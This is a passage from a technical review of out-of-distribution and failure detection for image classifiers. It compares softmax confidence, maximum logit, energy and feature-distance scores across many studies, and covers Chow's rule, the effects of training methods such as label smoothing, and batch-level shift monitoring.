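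The two scales are also not directly comparable, because a one-level change in subject may not be as large as a one-level change in style. At the lowest semantic levels, some of the "new" images show known objects, so part of the rise in AUROC at higher levels comes from having fewer of these mislabeled images. The study's sensitivity results do not include the maximum logit, so they cannot show whether it depends more on style than the MSP does.

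### New classes among corrupted images

Heavy snow affects a camera's images of both known and unknown objects. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, tested this case by applying the same 15 corruptions, at the highest severity, to both the ID and the OOD images. The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over five OOD datasets, with their own detector, DART, in the last row.

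| Detector | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: corrupted | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 61.6 |
| Maximum logit | 86.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 | 64.2 |
| Energy score | 85.5 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 64.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.6 | 26.3 | 70.0 | 59.2 |
| DART | 96.1 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 77.7 |

Corruption reduces the detection performance of the three logit scores by 9 to 14 points. On ImageNet, the maximum logit performs slightly worse than the MSP on clean images but almost three points better on corrupted ones. This is the reverse of the ImageNet-C result on ImageNet-OOD, where only the known images were corrupted. Corrupting both known and new images may lower the logits of both, so that the effect partly cancels out, while corrupting only the known images makes them look new. The two studies used different networks and OOD sets, so this explanation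 still needs a direct test.

The Mahalanobis distance performs far below chance on corrupted ImageNet images, usually scoring corrupted images of new classes as closer to the training data than corrupted images of known classes. Its training-feature statistics come from clean photographs and do not fit the corrupted images.

DART avoids this problem by learning from the incoming images. It relies on the observation that known and new classes remain separable along a line through the feature space, even though corruption moves the line. The method works on one batch of images at a time:

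1. In the first batch, it splits the images into high and low MSPs and averages the features of each group. The two averages serve as reference points for known and new classes.
2. In each later batch, it scores an image by its distance to the two points. An image 3 units from the known point and 9 from the new one gets 9 / (3 + 9), or 0.75.
3. It splits the batch by this score, discards outliers and moves each reference point towards the average of its group.
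4. At regular intervals, it compares the points with a fresh group of high-MSP images and swaps them if they appear to have changed places.

DART does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because noise and blur damage different layers. So the MSP is a weak detector on corrupted images, but it can still give a usable first guess.

The method needs a data stream containing both known and new classes, and the main tests used equal numbers of each. Lee and colleagues report that very uneven batches can destabilise it, although a different starting procedure kept it reliable when only 1% of the images were new. It also relies on the new images resembling one another, and its AUROC fell to 68.1% when the stream contained all five OOD datasets at once. On corrupted images from ImageNet-O, a dataset of pictures chosen to fool classifiers, it reached only 66.6%, compared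 with 62.2% for the MSP.

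## Tests of whether the score finds the classifier's errors

The MSP does best in most tests of failure detection, where a score should be low for wrong answers. On ImageNet-OOD, for example, it overtook the maximum logit once misclassified images of known classes also had to be flagged. A theoretical argument explains why the MSP succeeds and predicts when it should fail.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and passing an image to a person costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Answering is worthwhile if the chance of error is below c. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the chance that its top class is wrong is 1 − MSP, so it should answer when

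1 − MSP < c

and abstain otherwise. This is Chow's rule, which goes back to work that Chow published between 1957 and 1970, according to *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a cost of 0.2, where the classifier should answer if its top probability is above 0.8. Whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision.

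Whatever the penalty for rejecting an image, it is best to reject the images with the lowest MSP first. Ranking by MSP therefore leaves the fewest expected errors for any number of accepted images. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states that this result requires the estimated probabilities to equal the true ones for every image and class.

The maximum logit and the energy score have no such guarantee. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, an image with logits of 4, −2 and −3 has a 0.3% chance of being misclassified, while one with logits of 8, 7.5 and 1 has a 38% chance. Both scores are higher for the second image, so they would discard the prediction for the first image first, even though it is more likely to be correct.

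### Unknown classes and wrong probabilities

The softmax divides all the probability among the classes on the list. If an image has a chance q of showing an unknown class, the chance of error is 1 − (1 − q) × MSP, even when the probabilities for the known classes are correct. Take two images given to a classifier of cats and dogs:

| Image | MSP | Chance of an unknown class | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
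| Clear picture of a fox-like animal | 0.95 | 30% | 33.5% |
| Dim picture of a small dog | 0.80 | 1% | 20.8% |

The MSP is higher for the fox-like animal than for the dim picture, although the classifier is more likely to be wrong about the fox-like animal. If the penalty for passing an image to a person is 0.25, Chow's rule accepts both pictures, but only the dim one is worth answering. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs extreme cases where Chow's rule rejects every input, or accepts every input when the best rule would reject them all. It also derives a rule that combines confidence with an estimate of how unfamiliar the input is.

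The probabilities can also be wrong for known classes. If answers with an MSP of 0.99 are right 90% of the time and answers with an MSP of 0.90 are right 70% of the time, the MSP still ranks them correctly and only the threshold has to change. The ranking fails when the probabilities are inflated more for some images than for others. For example, the classifier might be right on 85% of clean images with an MSP of 0.85, but on only 60% of noisy images with an MSP of 0.95.

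Accurate probabilities do not guarantee a useful ranking either. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. But because every image gets the same score, the scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues therefore treat calibration and ranking as separate tasks.

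### Failures across six datasets

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, tissue slides from several hospitals, and ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes. They used ordinary test images, corrupted images, images of new classes, and images of known classes that came from a new source, such as another hospital, or showed a new kind, such as an unseen breed of a known animal. They trained convolutional networks (CNNs) and fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet.

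Their main measure was the AURC, which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over each possible number of accepted images. Suppose classifier A classifies five images, gets two wrong and gives those two the lowest scores. If it accepts the highest-scoring images first, its error rates after one to five images are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.13. Classifier B makes only one error but gives it the fourth-highest score, so its error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/5, which average 0.09. A's AUROC is 100% and B's is 75%, but B has the better AURC because it makes fewer errors.

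The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better. For the new-class rows, Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified images of known classes, so these rows measure only how well a score separates images of new classes from correctly classified images.

| Test | CNN: MSP | CNN: maximum logit | ViT: MSP | ViT: maximum logit | ViT: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, ordinary test images | 62.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
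| Wildlife, new cameras | 69.5 | 87.8 | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 143 | 143 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| ImageNet groups, new kinds | 175 | 188 | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 94.0 | 9.77 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 312 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, with house numbers as new classes | 429 | 421 | 404 | 401 | 410 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 312 | 318 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
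| House numbers, with CIFAR-100 as new classes | 55.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

The corruption rows average over 15 kinds of damage at five severities. The MSP beats the maximum logit in all four comparisons, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. Its lead with the CNN on CIFAR-100 is also misleading, because the maximum logit was tested on a slightly less accurate network (44.9% against 47.4% on the corrupted images). By AUROC, the maximum logit ranked the errors better than the MSP in that comparison. The ViT comparison is fairer because both scores used the same network. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the AUROC for finding errors was 92.8% with the MSP and 91.9% with the maximum logit. On corrupted CIFAR-100, it was 87.3% with the MSP and 84.9% with the maximum logit.

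The MSP loses its lead when the test images include new classes, as Chow's rule would predict. The differences look small partly because new classes make up most of the images in some of these tests. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, even a perfect score would give the CNN an AURC of about 409, compared with 421 for the maximum logit and 429 for the MSP. The maximum logit therefore improves on the MSP by 8 points out of a possible 20 or so.

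Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested from the literature beats the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. These baselines include a version of the MSP that runs the network 50 times with random units switched off and averages the probabilities. On corrupted CIFAR-10, averaging improved the CNN's AURC from 93.0 to 81.4. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the correct class, reached 88.8, which is better than the ordinary MSP but worse than the averaged one. For the ViT, averaging worsened the AURC from 9.77 to 18.2. The results therefore support softmax scores as a group more strongly than they support any one of them. The study did not test the energy score.

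Part of the MSP's poor reputation may come from rounding. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the MSP becomes exactly 1 when the top logit is more than about 17 above the others, so the most confident predictions all get the same score. With 64-bit arithmetic, the ViT's AUROC for finding errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 85.9% to 94.9%. The maximum logit avoids this problem because it does not go through the softmax, so a comparison that ignores rounding can favour it for reasons unrelated to what it measures.

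### Defining OOD by what the classifier gets wrong

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes defining OOD detection as rejecting whatever the deployed classifier gets wrong, which makes it the same task as failure detection. On this view, a detector should reject the altered images that the classifier gets wrong and accept the rest.

Averly and Chao tested the MSP on ImageNet-R to show that real classifiers fall between these extremes. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images.

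| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Share of ImageNet-R accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 77.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87.7% | 96.1% |

As classifiers become more accurate, the MSP accepts more of the altered images. This makes it worse at detecting the shift, but most of the extra images could be ones the better classifiers now label correctly.

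Averly and Chao then compared the MSP with the maximum logit, the energy score and two more elaborate detectors. With every classifier, the MSP was best at finding errors on ordinary ImageNet images. It was also generally best at separating right from wrong answers on four collections of altered or unusual images. No detector was consistently best on new classes.

They also report that errors on altered images are easier to detect when the classifier is more robust, but their use of F1 weakens this claim, because F1 can rise with the classifier's accuracy even if the detector is no better at finding errors. F1 combines the share of accepted images that are correctly classified with the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepts. A detector that accepts everything would have an F1 of 53% at an accuracy of 36.2% and 75% at an accuracy of 60.6%.

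The MSP can also fail badly at this task. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong with high confidence, the ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0%, yet the MSP accepted 81.5% of the images. Because of this selection, the figure does not measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

### A perfect OOD detector can miss errors

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues asked how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD detector, which they simulated using the true ID and OOD labels. They paired CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers with nine OOD sets each: three with new classes, three with altered images and three with adversarial attacks. They used two networks for each pairing, giving 54 scenarios.

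Even on new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most scenarios, because it accepted misclassified in-distribution images. It missed a larger share on altered or attacked images, where it also rejected many that the classifier got right.

This gap depends on how common OOD images are. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on 10,000 familiar images, so it makes 600 errors. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. If it adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 700, or 14%. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and new images can therefore make OOD detection look much more useful for safety than it would be where new classes are rare.

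Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: the MSP, the energy score, each of these combined with ReAct, the Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its features fall within the range seen in training. Statistical comparisons between the monitors gave different results for OOD detection and error detection. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from its OOD results. The researchers chose each adjustable threshold to give the best balance of precision and recall, so the monitors would probably do worse with thresholds set in advance.

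### Checking whether an answer survives small changes

If the MSP is sometimes overconfident, we can also test a prediction by checking whether it stays the same after a small change to the image. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image: a slight rotation, brightening, noise, extra contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the label stays the same with how little the top probability changes.

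On clean images, it found errors less well than the MSP in every family of models. The table shows the AUROC for three of them:

| Networks | MSP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs pretrained on ImageNet, with a new final layer | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| Vision transformers, with a new final layer | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 90.4% |

For the pretrained CNNs, the maximum logit reached only 80.4% and the energy score 78.4%. Kalita and Singh attribute the energy score's weakness partly to the final layers, which were trained too briefly to scale the logits well. The gap may therefore be smaller on other networks.

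They also proved why consistency adds so little. A change can flip the label only if the logits move by at least the gap between the two largest logits divided by √2. With logits of 8, 2 and 1, the gap is 6, so the logits would have to move by at least 4.2. The original output already contains the gap, so consistency adds information only if, for the same gap, the logits move by different amounts when the answer is wrong than when it is right. On clean images with similar gaps, these amounts hardly differed, and the size of the movement identified errors with an AUROC of 51.5%.

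The same networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave a more mixed result on CIFAR-10-C. Over all 19 corruptions and five severities, the AUROC for finding errors was 83.5% for the MSP and 82.8% for the consistency score. But on the four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the logit gap by 5 to 11 points. On those images, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on blurring alone reached an AUROC of 87.8% on noisy images, compared with 75.3% for the logit gap.

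This is the case where Chow's rule should fail, because noise makes the probabilities wrong by different amounts for different images. But the remedy requires knowing about the noise in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence and measured how much consistency added on noisy images:

| Labelled images used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC on noise |
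|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 13 points |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 6.7 points |
| Other corruptions, with no noise | 0.2 points |
| Clean images only | 0.9 points |

Consistency checks also miss errors caused by a change in how common the classes are. Kalita and Singh trained classifiers on retinal scans in which one disease, drusen, made up 8% of the images, then tested them on equal numbers of scans from each of four classes. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers were as stable as its other answers. Adjusting all the networks' probabilities for the new class proportions raised the average share of drusen scans they recognised from 14% to 53%, but this adjustment requires knowing or estimating the new proportions.

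Other recent results on clean images mostly favour the MSP. Some methods score higher, but most of them need extra computation, tuning or data. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, found an AUROC of 92.3% for the MSP on CIFAR-10 errors and 82.2% for a feature distance, using a single trained network. In Kalita and Singh's tests, averaging the probabilities over slightly shifted and mirrored copies of an image raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 92.0% to 93.9%. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, report 89.8% for the MSP and 91.3% for ODIN on another CIFAR-10 network, a difference close to the MSP's variation between runs. OpenMix, a training method that uses 300,000 additional images, reached 95.5%.

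### Shifts that matter before they cause errors

Judging a score only by the errors it catches may overlook a change in the data that matters even while most answers are still right. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10's test images in steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. A team whose camera had started to drift in this way would want to know at the first step. A perfect error detector would still accept about four in five images at that step and give no direct warning that accuracy would fall further.

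The best reply is that early warning is a different task from deciding which answers to trust. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would throw away about four correct answers for each error it caught, but a warning about the camera does not require rejecting any images. Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a whole set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level, so that the warning depends on lost accuracy instead of a visible change. But measuring accuracy requires labels, which a deployed system usually lacks.

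Many shifts are also harmless. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict patients' survival, found that three changes in how scans were made lowered a performance measure by 0.040 to 0.061, while a change in slice thickness lowered it by only 0.001. Similarly, in tests on robots, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that detectors based on unusual internal features gave very uneven results, and notes that a robot can complete its task even when those features look unfamiliar.

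This reply justifies using error detection to decide which answers to accept, but it does not show that an error detector gives good early warning. The MSP can fall before the label changes, as it seems to on brightened ImageNet photographs, but a robust classifier may show little sign of a shift until it starts making more errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies harmful shift in models for tabular data, compares tests on a batch's softmax outputs with tests on the model's internal features. The feature tests can respond to shifts that never affect the labels, which is useful for monitoring drift but causes false alarms when the aim is only to catch wrong answers.

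## Experiments that change only how the classifier was trained

Logit scores come from the classifier's outputs, so a change in training can change them even when the test images stay the same. Most of the comparisons so far used a few networks, or networks that differed in several ways at once, as in the NINCO tests. To isolate the effect of training, researchers need many networks of the same design, trained on the same images by different methods.

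### The claim that better classifiers are better detectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes are better at detecting new ones. They trained small networks on some of the classes in datasets of digits, house numbers and photographs, and used other classes as OOD data. Across three training methods, including an ordinary classifier scored by its MSP, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

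However, this figure mixes results from different datasets. Digits are easier than varied photographs both to classify and to separate from new classes, which would produce a correlation even if improving a particular classifier did nothing for detection. The ImageNet results avoid this problem because they compare different networks on the same images. The correlation there was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in depth, it was at least 0.99 in both tests.

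Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the link between accuracy and detection. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training would produce a perfectly calibrated network. More accurate networks should be closer to this ideal, so their low confidence should be a better sign that an image belongs to a new class. But calibration is measured only on images of known classes, so a well-calibrated network can still be confident on images of new ones.

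Galil and colleagues (2023) reported a similar correlation for the MSP across many pretrained networks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) object that both studies compared many architectures using few detectors. Neither study can therefore separate the effect of training from the effects of a network's design and size.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. One used the original training method. Fifteen used adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly, and 22 were trained on images altered in various ways. Seven used contrastive or self-supervised learning, ten used modern recipes that combine several techniques, and one kept its random spatial filters fixed.

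They tested 21 detectors on eight OOD sets of four kinds:

- near: NINCO and the hard half of SSB
- far: iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O
- extreme: MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing
- synthetic: NINCO's simple artificial images

The table shows nine of the networks, with AUROC and FPR95 averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. All figures are percentages. TorchVision and timm are software libraries that distribute trained networks.

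| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55 | 70.62 | 73.24 |
| Original method | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| timm A3 recipe | 77.45 | 79.07 | 72.55 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
| timm A1 recipe | 80.14 | 84.65 | 57.85 |
| timm A1h recipe | 80.15 | 75.69 | 69.05 |
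| TorchVision 2 recipe | 80.92 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

Detection tended to improve with accuracy among networks up to the original network's accuracy of 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate networks, it declined slightly as accuracy rose (−0.082). The correlation across all the networks was only 0.04.

These coefficients understate the pattern because they pool results from every detector on every kind of OOD data, and those results differ for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists an average AUROC for each network. The rank correlation between these averages and accuracy is about 0.96 for the adversarially trained networks and −0.58 for the 27 networks at or above the original accuracy.

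The rise comes mainly from adversarial training, which lowered both accuracy and detection. Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two within the groups trained with augmentation, with contrastive or self-supervised learning, or with modern recipes. Accuracy is also unlikely to cause the decline. MixUp, AugMix and timm A3 have almost the same accuracy, but their average AUROCs range from 79% to 90%. The A1 and A1h recipes differ by only 0.01 points in accuracy but by 9 points in AUROC.

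Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD data | 34.22% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Other combinations of these factors | 17.35% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The share for pairing measures how much the detectors' relative performance changes from one network to another. It is larger than the shares for the network and the detector combined, and it rises to about a third when the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle, are excluded. Training can therefore change which detector works best, much as switching between vision-language models did. Many detectors had their best or nearly best results on the original network, which researchers usually use to develop and test them.

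### How mixing images changes the logits

MixUp blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions. If a picture is 70% dog and 30% car, the network is trained to give "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "car" 0.3. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and splits the label in proportion to their areas. Both discourage the network from giving all the probability to one class. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines them with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a running average of the network's weights.

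Krumpl and colleagues measured how these methods affect the features and the maximum logit, using iNaturalist as the OOD data. The table gives the total variance of the features relative to TorchVision 2.

| Training method | Variance of the features | FPR95 of the maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 4.20 | 30.62% |
| MixUp | 2.39 | 57.70% |
| CutMix | 1.34 | 70.93% |
| TorchVision 2 recipe | 1.00 | 77.52% |

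They attribute this to the newer methods compressing the features. Because the final layer computes the logits from the features, the maximum logits then fall in a narrower range, where ID and OOD images overlap more.

However, a narrower range of logits does not by itself cause overlap. If every logit shrank by the same factor, the maximum logit would rank the images in the same order, and FPR95 would not change. The newer methods must therefore have affected the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images differently.

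The energy score is probably vulnerable too, because it is usually close to the maximum logit. Krumpl and colleagues show its results only in charts, but they give numbers for ReAct, a detector usually built on the energy score. ReAct's FPR95 rose from 16.75% with the original training method to 88.55% with TorchVision 2. The standard ConvNeXt training recipe includes MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing, which may also explain why the energy score did so much worse than the MSP on NINCO with a ConvNeXt-B that had no broad pre-training.

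### Label smoothing, step by step

Ordinary cross-entropy training uses a target probability of 1 for the labelled class. The softmax only approaches 1 as the labelled class's logit rises further above the others, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. Label smoothing uses targets the network can reach. With n classes and a smoothing strength α, the target is 1 − α + α/n for the labelled class and α/n for every other class. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The network meets them when the labelled class's logit is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, above each of the others, and a larger gap raises the loss.

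Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, derived why this affects right and wrong answers differently:

1. Ordinary training pushes a class's logit up or down in proportion to p minus the predicted probability, where p is the true probability of the class.
2. Label smoothing replaces p with (1 − α)p + α/n, which lowers the upward push by α(p − 1/n).
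3. For the class the network chooses, p is the chance that its answer is right. The extra downward pressure on the maximum logit is therefore greatest when the answer is most likely to be right.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, this downward pressure is 0.09 when the answer is certain to be right, 0.04 when it has an even chance of being right, and −0.01, a slight upward push, when it is certain to be wrong.

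If a network fitted the smoothed targets perfectly, its MSP would still rank images correctly, because smoothing lowers the highest probabilities without changing their order. But real networks fit some images better than others. Among predictions that would otherwise have the same confidence, label smoothing lowers the correct ones more, so the wrong ones move up in the ranking.

Xia and colleagues tested this by training networks that differed only in α. In one test, they combined ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes, and accepted the 10% of images with the highest MSP.

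| Smoothing strength α | Errors among accepted photographs | Errors among accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

Label smoothing improved accuracy on the full set of images but made the most confident answers less reliable. The number of accepted sketches also rose from 1,148 without smoothing to 2,362 with the strongest smoothing.

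These tests concern the classifier's errors, but a similar effect could weaken the detection of new classes. Label smoothing lowers the top logits of familiar images, while the loss never directly limits the logits of images from classes missing from the training data. This would produce the kind of overlap that Krumpl and colleagues observed, although their TorchVision 2 network combines too many techniques to isolate the effect of label smoothing.

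Xia and colleagues found that dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size, and using the largest result as the score, recovers much of the failure-detection performance lost to label smoothing. In a network trained with smoothing, wrong answers tend to have a higher maximum logit than right answers with the same MSP, and the division lowers their scores. The division made little difference to networks trained without smoothing.

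Vaze and colleagues used label smoothing, along with longer training and better augmentation, to improve both accuracy and new-class detection on small datasets. Because they combined these techniques, the overall improvement does not show that label smoothing helped.

### Training on wrong labels

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, also lowered accuracy, but by training classifiers on wrong labels. They used three network designs and 22 sets of labels for small photographs and pictures of clothing. Some of the wrong labels were real annotation errors, and others were artificial. They repeated the training runs and saved two versions of each network, then tested 20 detectors on the resulting 396 classifiers.

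The median AUROC fell by more than 5% when only 9% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong. The table shows the best AUROC, in per cent, each detector reached on any network trained with a given set of real labels. The GRAM detector compares relationships between features at several layers with those seen in training.

| Training data | Wrong labels | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
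| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 85.2 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 82.5 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Clothing | 0% | 77.6 | 83.3 | 85.2 | 91.0 |
| Clothing | 38% | 66.0 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 89.1 |

Picking the best network for each detector makes all these figures optimistic. Even so, the three logit scores lost 7 to 12 points at the highest noise levels, while GRAM lost 2 to 6. Random label errors usually hurt detection more than the same number of human errors, which cluster on confusing classes and images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that random errors make the network less confident about all familiar images.

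Of the 20 detectors, the MSP had the AUROC that correlated most strongly with classifier accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues attribute this to the MSP's difficulty in separating misclassified images from OOD images, a weakness also found on ImageNet-OOD. In their tests, its median AUROC for this task was about 50%. Less accurate classifiers misclassify more images, which lowers the MSP's overall AUROC.

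Across the networks tested by Krumpl and colleagues, the MSP had an AUROC of 90.72% for correctly classified images against OOD images and 67.70% for misclassified ones. If these two figures stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 55% to 76% would add almost 5 points to the overall AUROC, but raising it from 76% to 81% would add only about one. A training recipe that makes the logits less informative can easily cancel that one-point gain. The gap between the two figures nearly disappeared in networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, so higher accuracy would do little to raise their overall AUROC in this way.

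### Why the reported correlations disagree

Accuracy and AUROC were also positively correlated in a test on plankton photographs. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) trained four network designs on 54 classes from Daya Bay in China and tested five detectors on them, including the MSP and the energy score. The rank correlation was 0.667 for 26 other classes, mostly plankton, and 0.609 for bubbles, particles and similar debris. For unrelated images such as digits and scenes, it was 0.248, which was not statistically significant.

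All four designs used the same plain training recipe, so this test does not contradict the decline that Krumpl and colleagues found with newer recipes. The test is also weak evidence for a general rule, because the correlation depends heavily on one less accurate network. The vision transformer reached only 90.5% accuracy, while the other three designs were between 94.9% and 96.2%. The significance tests also appear to treat 20 results from four designs as independent. In the wider benchmark, the transformer was the least accurate of nine designs, yet it gave the highest average AUROC on debris and unrelated images for both the maximum logit and the energy score.

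The range of accuracy explains part of the conflict. Adversarial training and wrong labels both lowered accuracy below the usual level, and detection fell with it. The mix of architectures explains another part, because a deeper ResNet trained in the same way may learn better features, which would help with both classification and detection, whereas MixUp and label smoothing raise accuracy but also change the targets that shape the logits. AugMix slightly improved both accuracy and detection, so higher accuracy does not have to make detection worse.

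The decline may not be limited to ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, each trained only on ImageNet but with a different method, and found that higher accuracy did not come with better detection. Detectors based on distances or feature statistics did better on these networks than detectors that reshape activations. Because this test covered only four networks, it is much weaker evidence than the main experiment.

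## Batches, combined scores and alarm thresholds

AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 9,900 normal inputs flags the other 495. If the detector has an FPR95 of 40%, it accepts 40 of the 100 OOD inputs and flags 60. Only 60 of its 555 alarms, or about 11%, are correct.

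This is a fairly good detector by the usual measures. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an FPR95 of 40% corresponds to an AUROC of about 91%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of normal and shifted inputs, 92% of its alarms would be real. With 1% shifted inputs, a stricter threshold makes each alarm more trustworthy but misses more of the shift:

| Normal inputs accepted | False alarms | Shifted inputs caught | Share of alarms that are real |
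|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 495 | 60 | 11% |
| 99% | 99 | 33 | 25% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 12 | 54% |

### Pooling scores over a batch

A new camera or a dirty lens changes many images at once, so a monitor can compare the average score of a batch with the average for clean images. Suppose a score has an AUROC of only 56%, again with bell curves of equal width. The average scores of clean and shifted images then differ by about 0.21 standard deviations. This difference is too small to detect from a single image, and a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images would also accept 92% of the shifted ones.

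The average score of 500 independent images varies much less than the score of a single image. Its standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average, is 1/√500, or about 0.045, of the standard deviation of single scores. The shift is therefore about 4.8 standard errors, which chance alone would almost never produce.

This calculation assumes that the clean average is known exactly. If it is estimated from 500 clean images, the shift is only 3.4 standard errors. With 50 clean images, the shift is 1.4 standard errors, and even an unlimited number of new images would raise it only to 1.5.

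Detecting a weaker signal takes a larger batch. Kozyra and Reinert's AUROC of 53.2% for the MSP on brightened CIFAR-10 images corresponds to a difference in mean score of about 0.11 standard deviations. A monitor would need a batch of about 1,800 images for that difference to reach 4.8 standard errors. These numbers are only a rough guide because MSPs are not normally distributed.

Pooling does not help if the average score stays the same. This can happen when a classifier is robust to the change, or when some scores rise and others fall by similar amounts. The monitor then has to measure something else, for example by using a detector built to detect corruption.

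It also works poorly when few inputs change. If only 10% of the images in the batch are shifted, the average moves by 0.021 standard deviations, or half a standard error over 500 images. Getting back to the original 4.8 standard errors would take a batch of 50,000 images.

A change in class proportions can have the opposite effect and cause an alarm when every image looks normal. Suppose cats make up 10% of the clean images and their scores average 0.4 standard deviations below the overall mean. If their share rises to 60%, the batch average falls by 0.22 standard deviations, about as much as in the original example. The data has shifted, but there is nothing wrong with the lens.

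Successive video frames are not independent, so 500 frames of the same street contain much less evidence than 500 separate photographs, and the standard error is larger than the formula gives.

### Two-sample tests on softmax outputs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made an early systematic comparison of batch tests for image classifiers. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Their most successful version used a ResNet-18's softmax outputs:

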